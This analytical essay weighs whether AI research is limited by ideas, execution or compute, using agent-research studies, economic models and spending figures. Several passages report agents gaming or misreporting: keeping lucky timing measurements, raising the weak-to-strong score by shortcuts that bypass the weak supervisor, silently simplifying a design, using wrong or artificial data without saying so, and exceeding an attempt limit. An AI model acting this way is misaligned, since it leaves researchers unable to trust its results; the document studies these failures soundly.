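Better proposals would help a laboratory only if it were short of them, and people in the field disagree about whether any laboratory is. Anthropic reports an "explosion" of new ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations among its employees, "far more than we have the capacity to pursue". Sutskever told Patel that there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He sees some truth in the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, but he also likes someone's reply, which was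 to ask why nobody is having any ideas if they are so cheap.

His argument rests partly on history. In the 1990s, he says, computing power was the bottleneck, because people had good ideas but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. Computing power has since grown enormously, while the experiments behind famous ideas have stayed small. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he estimates are equivalent to about two of today's. If so few chips are enough to show that an idea works, then a lack of computing power isn't what limits companies with tens of thousands of them.

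Patel raised an objection that seems right. The Transformer became famous because it kept working as people tested it with more and more computing power, and a company with 50 ideas can't know which is the next Transformer until it has tested them the same way. Sutskever agreed with the history but maintained that his company had enough computing power to convince itself and others. Small experiments can turn up a good idea without proving that it's good, and MiniMax's experience with more efficient attention shows how badly a small trial can mislead.

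The two positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic's remark concerns work outside engineering and covers tools and initiatives as well as research hypotheses, and the company doesn't say there how good the extra ideas are. Anthropic also agrees that ideas on the scale of the Transformer are rare. The two sides disagree about the value of ordinary ideas, such as one that makes training 2 per cent cheaper. A long backlog of these ideas means that execution is holding research back if hundreds of them add up to most of the progress, but the backlog is mostly of little use if progress has to wait for something new. Each view also suits the company that holds it. Anthropic sells a model that carries out ideas, while Safe Superintelligence has raised far less money than its largest rivals and needs ideas to matter more than chips.

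A laboratory could use its own records to check whether it had a backlog of good ideas. For every improvement it adopted in the past year, it could look up when somebody first proposed the idea and when the first test began. If successful ideas typically waited months, there were good ideas available for someone to try, but if most were tested within days, the laboratory was using up good ideas as fast as they came. It would have to exclude ideas that were delayed for some other reason, such as needing a larger model to try them on.

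The laboratory could also test its backlog by trying the 40 ideas its researchers rank highest and another 40 drawn at random from the rest. If the random ideas succeed nearly as often, good ideas are plentiful and the ranking adds little. If nearly all the random ideas fail while the top-ranked ideas do well, good ideas are scarce and the researchers can already recognise them. With 40 ideas in each group, the laboratory could distinguish a 30 per cent success rate from 5 per cent, but not from 20 per cent.

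The success rate over time is also informative, but harder to interpret. As coding agents let a laboratory test more ideas, the share that succeed should fall somewhat even if many good ideas remain, because researchers test their favourites first. The laboratory is running out of good ideas if ten times as many tests produce only slightly more successes, but not if successes rise nearly in proportion to tests.

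Comparing companies is less reliable, because several laboratories could keep arriving at the same improvements within weeks of one another for different reasons. There may be only a few good ideas to find, but staff also move between companies and everyone reads the same papers. Sutskever says that everyone started doing the same thing during the years of scaling, which would produce the same coincidences even if there were plenty of other ideas that nobody tried.

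A laboratory could test whether AI can relieve a shortage of good ideas by adding a model's proposals, unlabelled, to its backlog and comparing their success rate with that of its researchers' ideas. The 2025 study did something close to this, and carrying out 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours of expert work. A coding agent might do most of that work now, though its failures would be harder to interpret.

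## Letting agents run whole projects to see which step fails

If an agent can write the code and run the experiments cheaply, a laboratory can give it a whole project and examine the results. Execution should no longer limit the project, so a disappointing result suggests a problem with the ideas, the analysis, or the score the agent was trying to raise.

The argument only works if the agent's code did what the idea required. To tell a bad idea from a bad implementation, a laboratory can change one step and keep the rest the same, for example by giving the same idea to a different agent or to a person. Few published projects have done this, so most of their failures are harder to interpret than they look.

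Good results can also mislead. If an agent raises its score with a method that works nowhere else, the scoring is flawed.

### Problems with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

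The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic says in a footnote, so it doesn't mean that the company can train its own models 52 times as fast. If the chips do useful work only 1 per cent of the time under the starting code, an agent could make the code up to 100 times as fast. If engineers have already tuned the code until the chips do useful work half the time, nobody can more than double its speed without changing the computation itself.

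The task is better for comparing models than for comparing them with people, because the models all start from the same code and Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could reach in a week or a month. It also leaves out most of research. People chose the goal and the score is a measured time, so the result mainly shows that execution within a well-defined experiment is no longer much of an obstacle.

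In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models more freedom. Si's group had earlier found that AI ideas were much less appealing after people carried them out. For the new paper, the group built a system that carries out a model's ideas automatically and feeds the results back to that model.

One part of the system takes an idea written in plain words and asks a language model for ten versions of the necessary code change. If a version doesn't fit the existing code, the model can revise it up to twice. The first version that fits goes to a scheduler, which waits for free chips, and then to a worker program, which runs the experiment and records the score. These steps test whether the code fits and runs, but not whether it carries out the idea.

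The models worked on two tasks. One was to improve the reinforcement learning that teaches a small model to solve mathematics problems. The other came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas each. In the early rounds, about half of the ideas were variations on ones that had already beaten the starting code, and the rest had to be new. Later rounds used more variations.

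| Problem | Starting code | Best from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| NanoGPT training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The best human result in mathematics came from a Stanford graduate class that was assigned the same problem. The search beat it narrowly, but the margin means little because the search's score is the highest among hundreds of ideas tried on the same validation problems, so it probably includes some luck. The top student's score may too.

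In the speedrun, the search made training 1.8 times as fast, while the contest's many human contributors had made it 17 times as fast over about a year and a half. On a logarithmic scale, the search achieved about a fifth of the human speedup.

Of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet had the winning mathematics recipe by round 2, when it found that a simpler learning rule beat the standard one in this set-up. It used that rule in every later round.

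Si and colleagues also varied which model wrote the code while keeping the source of ideas the same. Sonnet's mathematics ideas produced a valid result 84 per cent of the time when Sonnet wrote the code, but 42 per cent of the time when GPT-5 did. With GPT-5 writing the code, many ideas would have counted as failures for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Trouble implementing ideas can even cause a shortage of them. The group trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that scored well, and gave an idea zero if its code failed. Ideas the model reasoned about for longer failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. During training, the model's reasoning became shorter and its ideas simpler. On the speedrun problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The average score rose, but the best score did not.

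### When the easy gains are gone

METR (2026) tested agents on the same contest from a much harder starting point, the 78th record, set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each agent had five days, 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend on its own running costs and experiments.

METR compared agents with people using what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would make the same progress. Agents would make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

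To estimate the human effort for the comparison, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six changes that together cut training time by 9.8 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each accepted change, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. Its final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

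GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1's apparent gains disappeared when METR ran the final code again. The gains had come from keeping lucky measurements, so both models had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would make training about 4 per cent faster.

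The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the human price excludes chips, which made up roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks a cheaper set-up would not change the horizons much. Even if Opus 4.8 had made its 1.5 per cent gain for free, its horizon would be only about $3,750, the price of the same gain from a person. The horizons depend far more on the estimated price of human work. If a 1 per cent gain from a person cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

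The agents ran many experiments, but most of their ideas were small. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which were combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two best agents' changes, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. The maintainer did like GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which the agent came up with after timing each training step.

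Human contributors also ran short of ideas. They spent most of their time on approaches that failed, and once they had one that worked, they could usually carry it out quickly. They did most of their experiments on a single chip, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents had 32 chips and still found little. But a full training run in the contest takes less than two minutes, so this is evidence only about small experiments.

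METR had to discard earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, because the models remembered later records. One agent referred to "known speedrun improvements" before applying them. Si and colleagues started from slow code when better solutions were already public, so some of their gain may also have come from memory.

### Why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain

The apple-picking model, in which a robot picks every apple up to a certain height, gives a reason why agents start well and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, write it as

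share of apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples low enough for the agent, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Because people can reach the whole tree, their work shrinks both terms, while the agent's work shrinks only the first.

Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples. People find roughly a tenth of the remaining apples per $1,000, and the agent finds the ones within its reach at ten times that rate. With these invented figures, the shares picked are:

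| Spending | People alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 35% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon is about $5,000. Spending a second $5,000 on the agent adds less than half a percentage point because hardly any easy gains are left, while spending a second $5,000 on people adds 24 points.

A sensible manager would switch to people well before the horizon. The next dollar buys equal progress from either when the spending on the agent reaches

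x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

which is about $1,800 in this example. By then the agent has picked a third of all the apples, which would have taken about $4,100 of human work, so it has saved about $2,300. People then carry on, clearing the same proportion of what is left per dollar as before. In this model, a new agent produces a single jump in progress, and the next jump has to wait for an agent with a longer reach. Cunningham and Shetty expect actual progress to look smoother, partly because companies release new models so often.

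Their estimate that agents could do about a week of professional work in March 2026 is rough, since another passage gives around a month. METR's later result for Opus 4.8 is lower than both, since $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work. But the NanoGPT code already included some changes made by AI, so earlier agents had probably found some of the improvements that Opus 4.8 could have found.

Examples from other projects mostly fit the model. Cunningham and Shetty describe an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days and kept about 20. Those it kept sped up training by around 11 per cent, mainly by adjusting settings. People had contributed bigger ideas to the NanoGPT contest, such as Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights that cut training time by 21 per cent.

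In the model, the tree is fixed, but a discovery like Muon probably also creates new low apples, because any new method has settings to tune. Agents can then make further gains each time people have a good idea. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this effect and leave it out for simplicity. If it is large, agents and people working together could progress much faster than the model predicts.

### Projects with more freedom

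All these tasks came with a clear target and existing code to improve. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could advance quickly at some kinds of optimisation and still be unable to find some kinds of algorithmic improvement. Projects that leave more of the research to the agent are a better test of whether it can find them.

One such project concerned weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe how Anthropic gave it to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A small model labelled which of two chat replies was better, often wrongly, and a larger model had to learn from those labels. The agents chose the methods, ran the experiments and shared what they found. Their score was

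share of gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (score after training on correct labels − weak model's score)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five more days, using 800 agent hours and about $18,000 in computing and model costs.

The agents started with the researchers' code and had far more working time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The budgets were closer, because 112 hours at METR's rate of $150 an hour would cost about $17,000, excluding chips. The researchers were also adjusting known methods instead of inventing new ones. Even so, agents were good value for money on a clearly scored problem of this kind by April 2026.

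The methods transferred unevenly. According to figures quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best one recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the larger model's guesses, which were much worse for code. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using the company's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. That method had recovered 78 per cent of the gap in the small test, so the method that recovered 97 per cent might have done better. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences badly.

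Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, gave agents nearly the whole research process, from idea to finished paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and outlines. Claude Code, running models from 2025, wrote the code and the papers. The system generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers, and people chose four after consulting those papers' authors.

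Three of the four projects failed. The fourth tested a method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The method measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. It didn't work well, and the agents wrote a paper explaining why. A conference for papers with AI first authors accepted it, one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions.

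In a stricter test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question. The papers' authors, who knew the subject well, graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders rejected both results.

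### Sorting the failures by step

Agents working in parallel often settled on the same few ideas. Left to choose their own starting points, the nine agents in the weak-to-strong project soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own guesses. When people gave each agent a different direction, the ideas stayed varied, and the agents improved faster and reached a higher final score. So people supplied some of the variety in ideas, as well as the problem and the scoring method.

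In Trehan and Chopra's project, people had already filtered the ideas, and all three failures involved implementation. One plan called for combining two existing systems so that an agent could plan ahead inside a learned model of its surroundings. When training had completed only 1 per cent of its steps and was running into time limits, Claude Code replaced the design with a much simpler one, and the resulting program no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. It is especially troublesome for anyone looking for the bottleneck, because someone who read only the final score could easily blame the idea.

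The agents in the July 2026 study completed the engineering, so implementation may have become a smaller problem. They also didn't have to choose the question, so the remaining explanations for their failure are that they chose a poor approach, misread their results, or both.

Misread results are common in the other projects. In Trehan and Chopra's work, an agent claimed to have confirmed a hypothesis, but the error was zero only because the program used a placeholder reward. Another project's comparison method scored less than a tenth of its published result, a sign that something was wrong with the set-up.

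In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026), Claude Code tried to improve eleven published algorithms and reported success on all of them, each within a working day. But it sometimes used the wrong data file or an artificial dataset and presented plausible results without mentioning the problem. Suwannik caught these cases but didn't check the final programs independently, so the evidence for the eleven successes is the agent's own reports.

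Some failures in the weak-to-strong project occurred because agents could raise the score without getting closer to supervising a stronger model. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could label answers without using the weak model. On the coding data, they worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups had more correct programs. The researchers therefore kept both datasets out of the main search and used them only to test whether methods transferred. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting to designing good tests.

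Agents also misjudged when to stop. METR's software had to prompt them to continue because they often declared a task finished before trying very hard. One of Suwannik's experiments ran for 38 attempts, although the instructions allowed only 20. In others, Claude Code stopped at the first tiny improvement, as the instructions told it to. We can learn little from these projects about whether agents can tell when an approach is hopeless. Trehan and Chopra had built an agent to decide what to do after a failure, but people usually ended failed experiments before it could act.

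### How much a few projects can show

Two failures are weak evidence about how often agents fail. An agent that could answer half of such research questions would fail on two in a row a quarter of the time. It would take five failures in a row to make a success rate of one half implausible by the usual 5 per cent standard. Trehan and Chopra's single success in four attempts is compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 81 per cent. Acceptance by an experimental conference is also a generous definition of success.

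The cases are better evidence of how agents fail. One log of an agent swapping a difficult design for an easy one is enough to show that this happens. Several groups using different models and tasks also saw agents overrate their own results. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, though newer models may do it less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the NanoGPT results underwhelming but similarly says the newest models could change them.

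Agents did well on the projects that gave them a score and badly on the open-ended ones, where they had to judge for themselves. But the open-ended projects were also longer and harder, so the need for judgment may not explain the difference. A good researcher who was new to the topic might also make little progress on someone else's research question in six days. To find out, researchers would have to give the same questions and the same time to people who hadn't worked on them.

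Shadow evaluations, the tests Kirgis and colleagues run on unpublished papers, could also show which step fails. In three versions of the test, one agent would receive only the question, another the question and the paper's approach, and a third the results as well, so that it only had to interpret them. If agents failed with only the question but succeeded with the approach, they would be failing to come up with the idea. If they drew the wrong conclusion even with the results, they would be failing at analysis. Distinguishing a 20 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one would take roughly 20 to 25 papers per version. All three versions could use the same papers, as long as each agent started without any memory of the others' work.

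## Testing whether computing power limits the number of experiments

The NanoGPT contest involved only small experiments. At a frontier laboratory, researchers compete for the same chips, and one experiment on a large model can use many of them for days.

Suppose a laboratory's researchers prepare ten experiments a week and its chips can run ten. Coding agents then double the number prepared. The chips still run only ten, so the queue grows by ten every week, and after two months a new experiment waits about eight weeks to start. One of the five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 said that experiments were already queued for computing power, so abundant labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

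This laboratory still benefits somewhat from being able to produce code more easily. Its researchers can now choose the ten most promising of 20 experiments to run, though with forecasts that correlate only 0.3 with quality, the average experiment improves by a quarter of a standard deviation. Agents can also rewrite the code so that each experiment needs a third less chip time, which lets the same chips run 15 experiments a week instead of ten.

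### Running smaller experiments

Researchers can spend less time waiting for computing power by running smaller experiments, but results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. MiniMax tried an attention method that needed less computation, and it looked fine in small trials but failed at scale. A method can also work only on larger models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback works on GPT-3 but may not work on GPT-2.

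Suppose, in the selection model described earlier, that a large experiment uses as much computing power as 100 small ones and reveals an idea's true quality, while small results correlate only 0.5 with it. The best idea from ten large experiments is about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The same computing power allows 1,000 small experiments, and the idea that scores best in them is about 1.6 above average, so running a hundred times as many experiments gains almost nothing. Spending half the computing power on 500 small experiments and the other half on large tests of the five best ideas raises the figure to about 2.3. Making experiments easier to code can therefore help a laboratory that is short of chips, provided that small results are informative enough to produce a good shortlist.

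Small experiments may be least informative about the most important ideas. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most computing power to find and validate.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its computing power in 2024 from investor documents that journalists had seen. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development.

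Only about $500 million of that, or 10 per cent, went to the final training of released models. The other 90 per cent covered experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Some of this spending, such as that on generating training data, doesn't count as experimental compute in this report because it didn't pay for trial runs.

Most of the $500 million is the estimated cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that training it used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The top of all three gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The conclusion that final training is a minority of the spending therefore doesn't depend on the exact figures.

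*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
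| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to prove much either way. Denain and Wu also point out that spending is an imperfect measure of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while jobs fail and researchers debug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

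These shares show that companies value experiments highly compared with bigger final training runs, but they don't measure spending on chips relative to staff. A laboratory with a huge payroll and few chips could also spend 90 per cent of its computing budget on experiments.

### From spending to elasticities

Economists can make that comparison from a laboratory's budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million a year on chips and $300 million on researchers. If an extra dollar produced more research when spent on chips than on salaries, the laboratory should move money from salaries to chips until the last dollar spent on either produces the same amount. If its budget is already at that point, 1 per cent more chips costs $6 million and 1 per cent more researchers costs $3 million, so the extra chips must add twice as much research as the extra researchers.

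If doubling both inputs also doubles research effort, the elasticities add up to 1. They are then two-thirds for chips and one-third for researchers, the same as the spending shares. In general, for an input X with price p:

share of spending = pX / total cost = (∂R/∂X) × (X/R)

where R is research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use this result throughout their model. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If computing power made up nearly all the rest, its elasticity would be around two-thirds, which would make it the bottleneck.

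That conclusion assumes the laboratory can buy as much as it wants at the going price, which laboratories often can't. They order chips long in advance, and a company willing to pay for twice as many may have to wait a year for them. The share of its spending that goes to chips then understates how much additional chips would contribute. The same is true of researchers if there are too few of the people a company wants to hire.

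Laboratories may also misjudge what they need. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the spending shares are informative even then, because they reflect what a laboratory believes about its inputs. But someone trying to find out whether laboratories are short of chips would want better evidence than the laboratories' own beliefs.

Coding agents also blur the line between computing power and labour. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. An accountant would record this as spending on chips, although it buys something closer to labour.

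The argument also implies that chips can have the largest elasticity without being the best place to spend the next million dollars. If a laboratory has balanced its budget perfectly, another dollar does equally well anywhere, but chips can still have the largest elasticity because the laboratory spends so much on them.

### When researchers double and chips don't

Spending shares describe the effects of small changes, but predicting what happens when agents multiply the supply of labour also requires the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ per cent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case whichever input stays fixed limits output.

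The usual formula is

research effort = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where C is computing power, L is labour and a is the weight on computing power. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a).) Take equal weights and let both inputs start at 1, so that research effort is also 1. The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
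|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 35 | no ceiling |

Unless σ is close to zero, its value makes little difference when labour doubles. With 100 times the labour, a laboratory could work twice as fast or 35 times as fast, depending on σ. People who agree about the effect of coding assistants today can therefore disagree completely about the effect of a very large number of agents.

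The value of 0.7 is an estimate for people and machinery in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) criticises sceptics for applying such numbers to AI research. Economists typically estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over a hundredfold change. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, while agents may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

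### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time. If laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee, the two are probably easy to exchange. The equation is

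ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave σ = 2.58, which makes computing power and people strong substitutes.

But researchers may need to run experiments close in size to the best current models, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could run. Although computation had become cheaper, the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would not speed up research.

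The gap between the two versions remained in most of the checks. With data from DeepMind alone, which has the best wage figures, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, and in their model, whether the value is above or below 1 determines whether a shortage of computing power eventually halts an acceleration.

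The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so it isn't reassuring that the equation explains 98 per cent of the variation.

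Epoch AI's estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training casts more doubt on the assumption. It implies that the company used about nine times as much compute for everything else as for final training, not a third as much. A constant error in this ratio would leave σ unchanged, but the true ratio probably rose or fell over the decade, so both estimates of σ could be wrong.

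Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive because of the data and because it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs.

Forethought has a good argument against the most pessimistic reading. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to. If progress depended strictly on the number of these experiments, it would have slowed, but it didn't. Better algorithms also let the same chips train more models of a given ability. Forethought's guess amounts to a σ between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least about 30 times the current pace. That guess rests partly on a feeling that a ceiling below 10 times is implausible, and Forethought admits that a sceptic could accept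 a low ceiling.

For a rough comparison, the five interviewees imagined 900 times as much labour and expected progress to be 2 to 20 times faster. In the formula with equal weights, this gives a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93. Their guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence, and they assumed that computing power would keep growing at its usual rate. Still, their answers suggest that labour and computing power are complements with some room for substitution, which is more believable than either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

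### Why laboratories didn't just hire more programmers

Sceptics of coding agents sometimes argue that if a shortage of people to write and debug code had been holding back the leading laboratories, they could have used their billions of dollars to hire thousands more programmers before agents existed. Since the laboratories didn't, the sceptics conclude that this extra labour can't have been worth much to them, and that agents that supply it can't be worth much either.

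Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, not far behind the supply of chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. Those counts include salespeople and office staff, so they don't show how many programmers the companies added, but they give no sign that the companies had stopped wanting people.

The same argument would show that chips weren't the limit, since rich companies could have bought more of those too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's count. If a company is buying more of every input as fast as it can, its spending doesn't show which input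 it lacks most.

A company's hiring shows the value of the last person it hired. Suppose a programmer costs $500,000 a year, including her manager's time and the chips she needs. A sensible laboratory hires until the next programmer would add less than that. If an agent can do the same work for $50,000, every job worth between $50,000 and $500,000 becomes worth doing. The laboratory may have many such jobs that it had good reason not to hire people for. So the hiring argument shows that more programming was worth less than the cost of hiring someone to do it, but that work could still be valuable.

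New staff also need time to learn the code and create more meetings, and agents may avoid both problems. One of Forethought's interviewees thought human companies lose a great deal to poor communication, with executives who become bottlenecks for information and teams that do work of doubtful value. But the same person suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that happen anyway. Agents have coordination problems too, as when the nine agents converged on the same few ideas, and somebody has to read what they produce. Agents have a clearer advantage in speed, because a company that can hire ten programmers still can't hire one who works ten times as fast.

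Perhaps the laboratories wanted more people but couldn't find good ones. One interviewee thought that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, was limited more by talent than by computing power. On this explanation, labour was scarce, but the shortage may have been of people who could both write code and judge which experiments to run. An agent that only writes code would then give laboratories more of a skill they could already hire.

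The hiring argument is fair evidence that rich laboratories had no severe shortage of ordinary programming before agents arrived. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when programming becomes ten times cheaper.

### Experiments that could settle it

Asking research managers would be the cheapest test. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking how much more progress they would make with

- A: twice the researchers and the same computing power
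- B: twice the computing power and the same researchers
- C: twice of both

If B is larger than A, computing power is the bottleneck. The answers also give the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the formula above, A × B is smaller than C when the inputs are complements, equal when σ is 1, and larger when they are substitutes. Suppose a manager answers 1.1, 1.5 and 2. Then A × B is 1.65, which is less than 2, so the inputs are complements. Solving the formula gives a σ of about 0.3 and an elasticity of computing power of about 0.76, so this manager's group is badly short of chips and couldn't easily work around the shortage.

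Managers would need clear instructions. "Twice the researchers" could mean new recruits who spend six months learning the code, or copies of the present staff who are productive at once, and managers' answers would differ a lot depending on which they assumed. Managers who are competing for chips might also exaggerate B. METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

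A better test would randomly vary how much of both inputs, labour and chips, each team gets. One group would keep its usual amounts, another would get more labour, another more chips, and another more of both. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as the ideal evidence but expensive. Doubling the inputs would be a poor design, because the table shows that σ matters little for increases of that size. If the logarithm of progress has a standard deviation of 0.6 across projects and σ is 0.5, a test that doubled the inputs would need about 800 projects per group to show that they are complements. With tenfold increases, about ten projects per group would be enough.

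A laboratory can give a team ten times its usual budget for agents for three months, but it can't give the team ten times as many people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in this way because it costs less. The test also suits the evaluation of coding agents because it measures what more of their labour adds when the number of chips stays fixed. The agents' own computing costs should come out of a separate budget so that a team that receives more agents doesn't lose chips for its experiments.

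The laboratory would have to stop teams from lending each other chips. It would also have to retest their improvements on a much larger model, because a team with 80 agents and eight chips might report dozens of successes that disappear at that size. If the improvements also work on the larger model, small experiments can replace large ones more often than MiniMax's experience suggests, and a long queue for the biggest machines matters less.

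## Reading a laboratory's own records for signs of acceleration

Laboratories already hold much of the evidence about their own bottlenecks. Version control records every code change, the scheduler records how long each job waited for chips, and the accounts show spending on salaries and computing. Using these records costs far less than running a randomised trial and doesn't rely on staff guessing how much faster they work, a kind of evidence that METR (2026) criticised again in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report.

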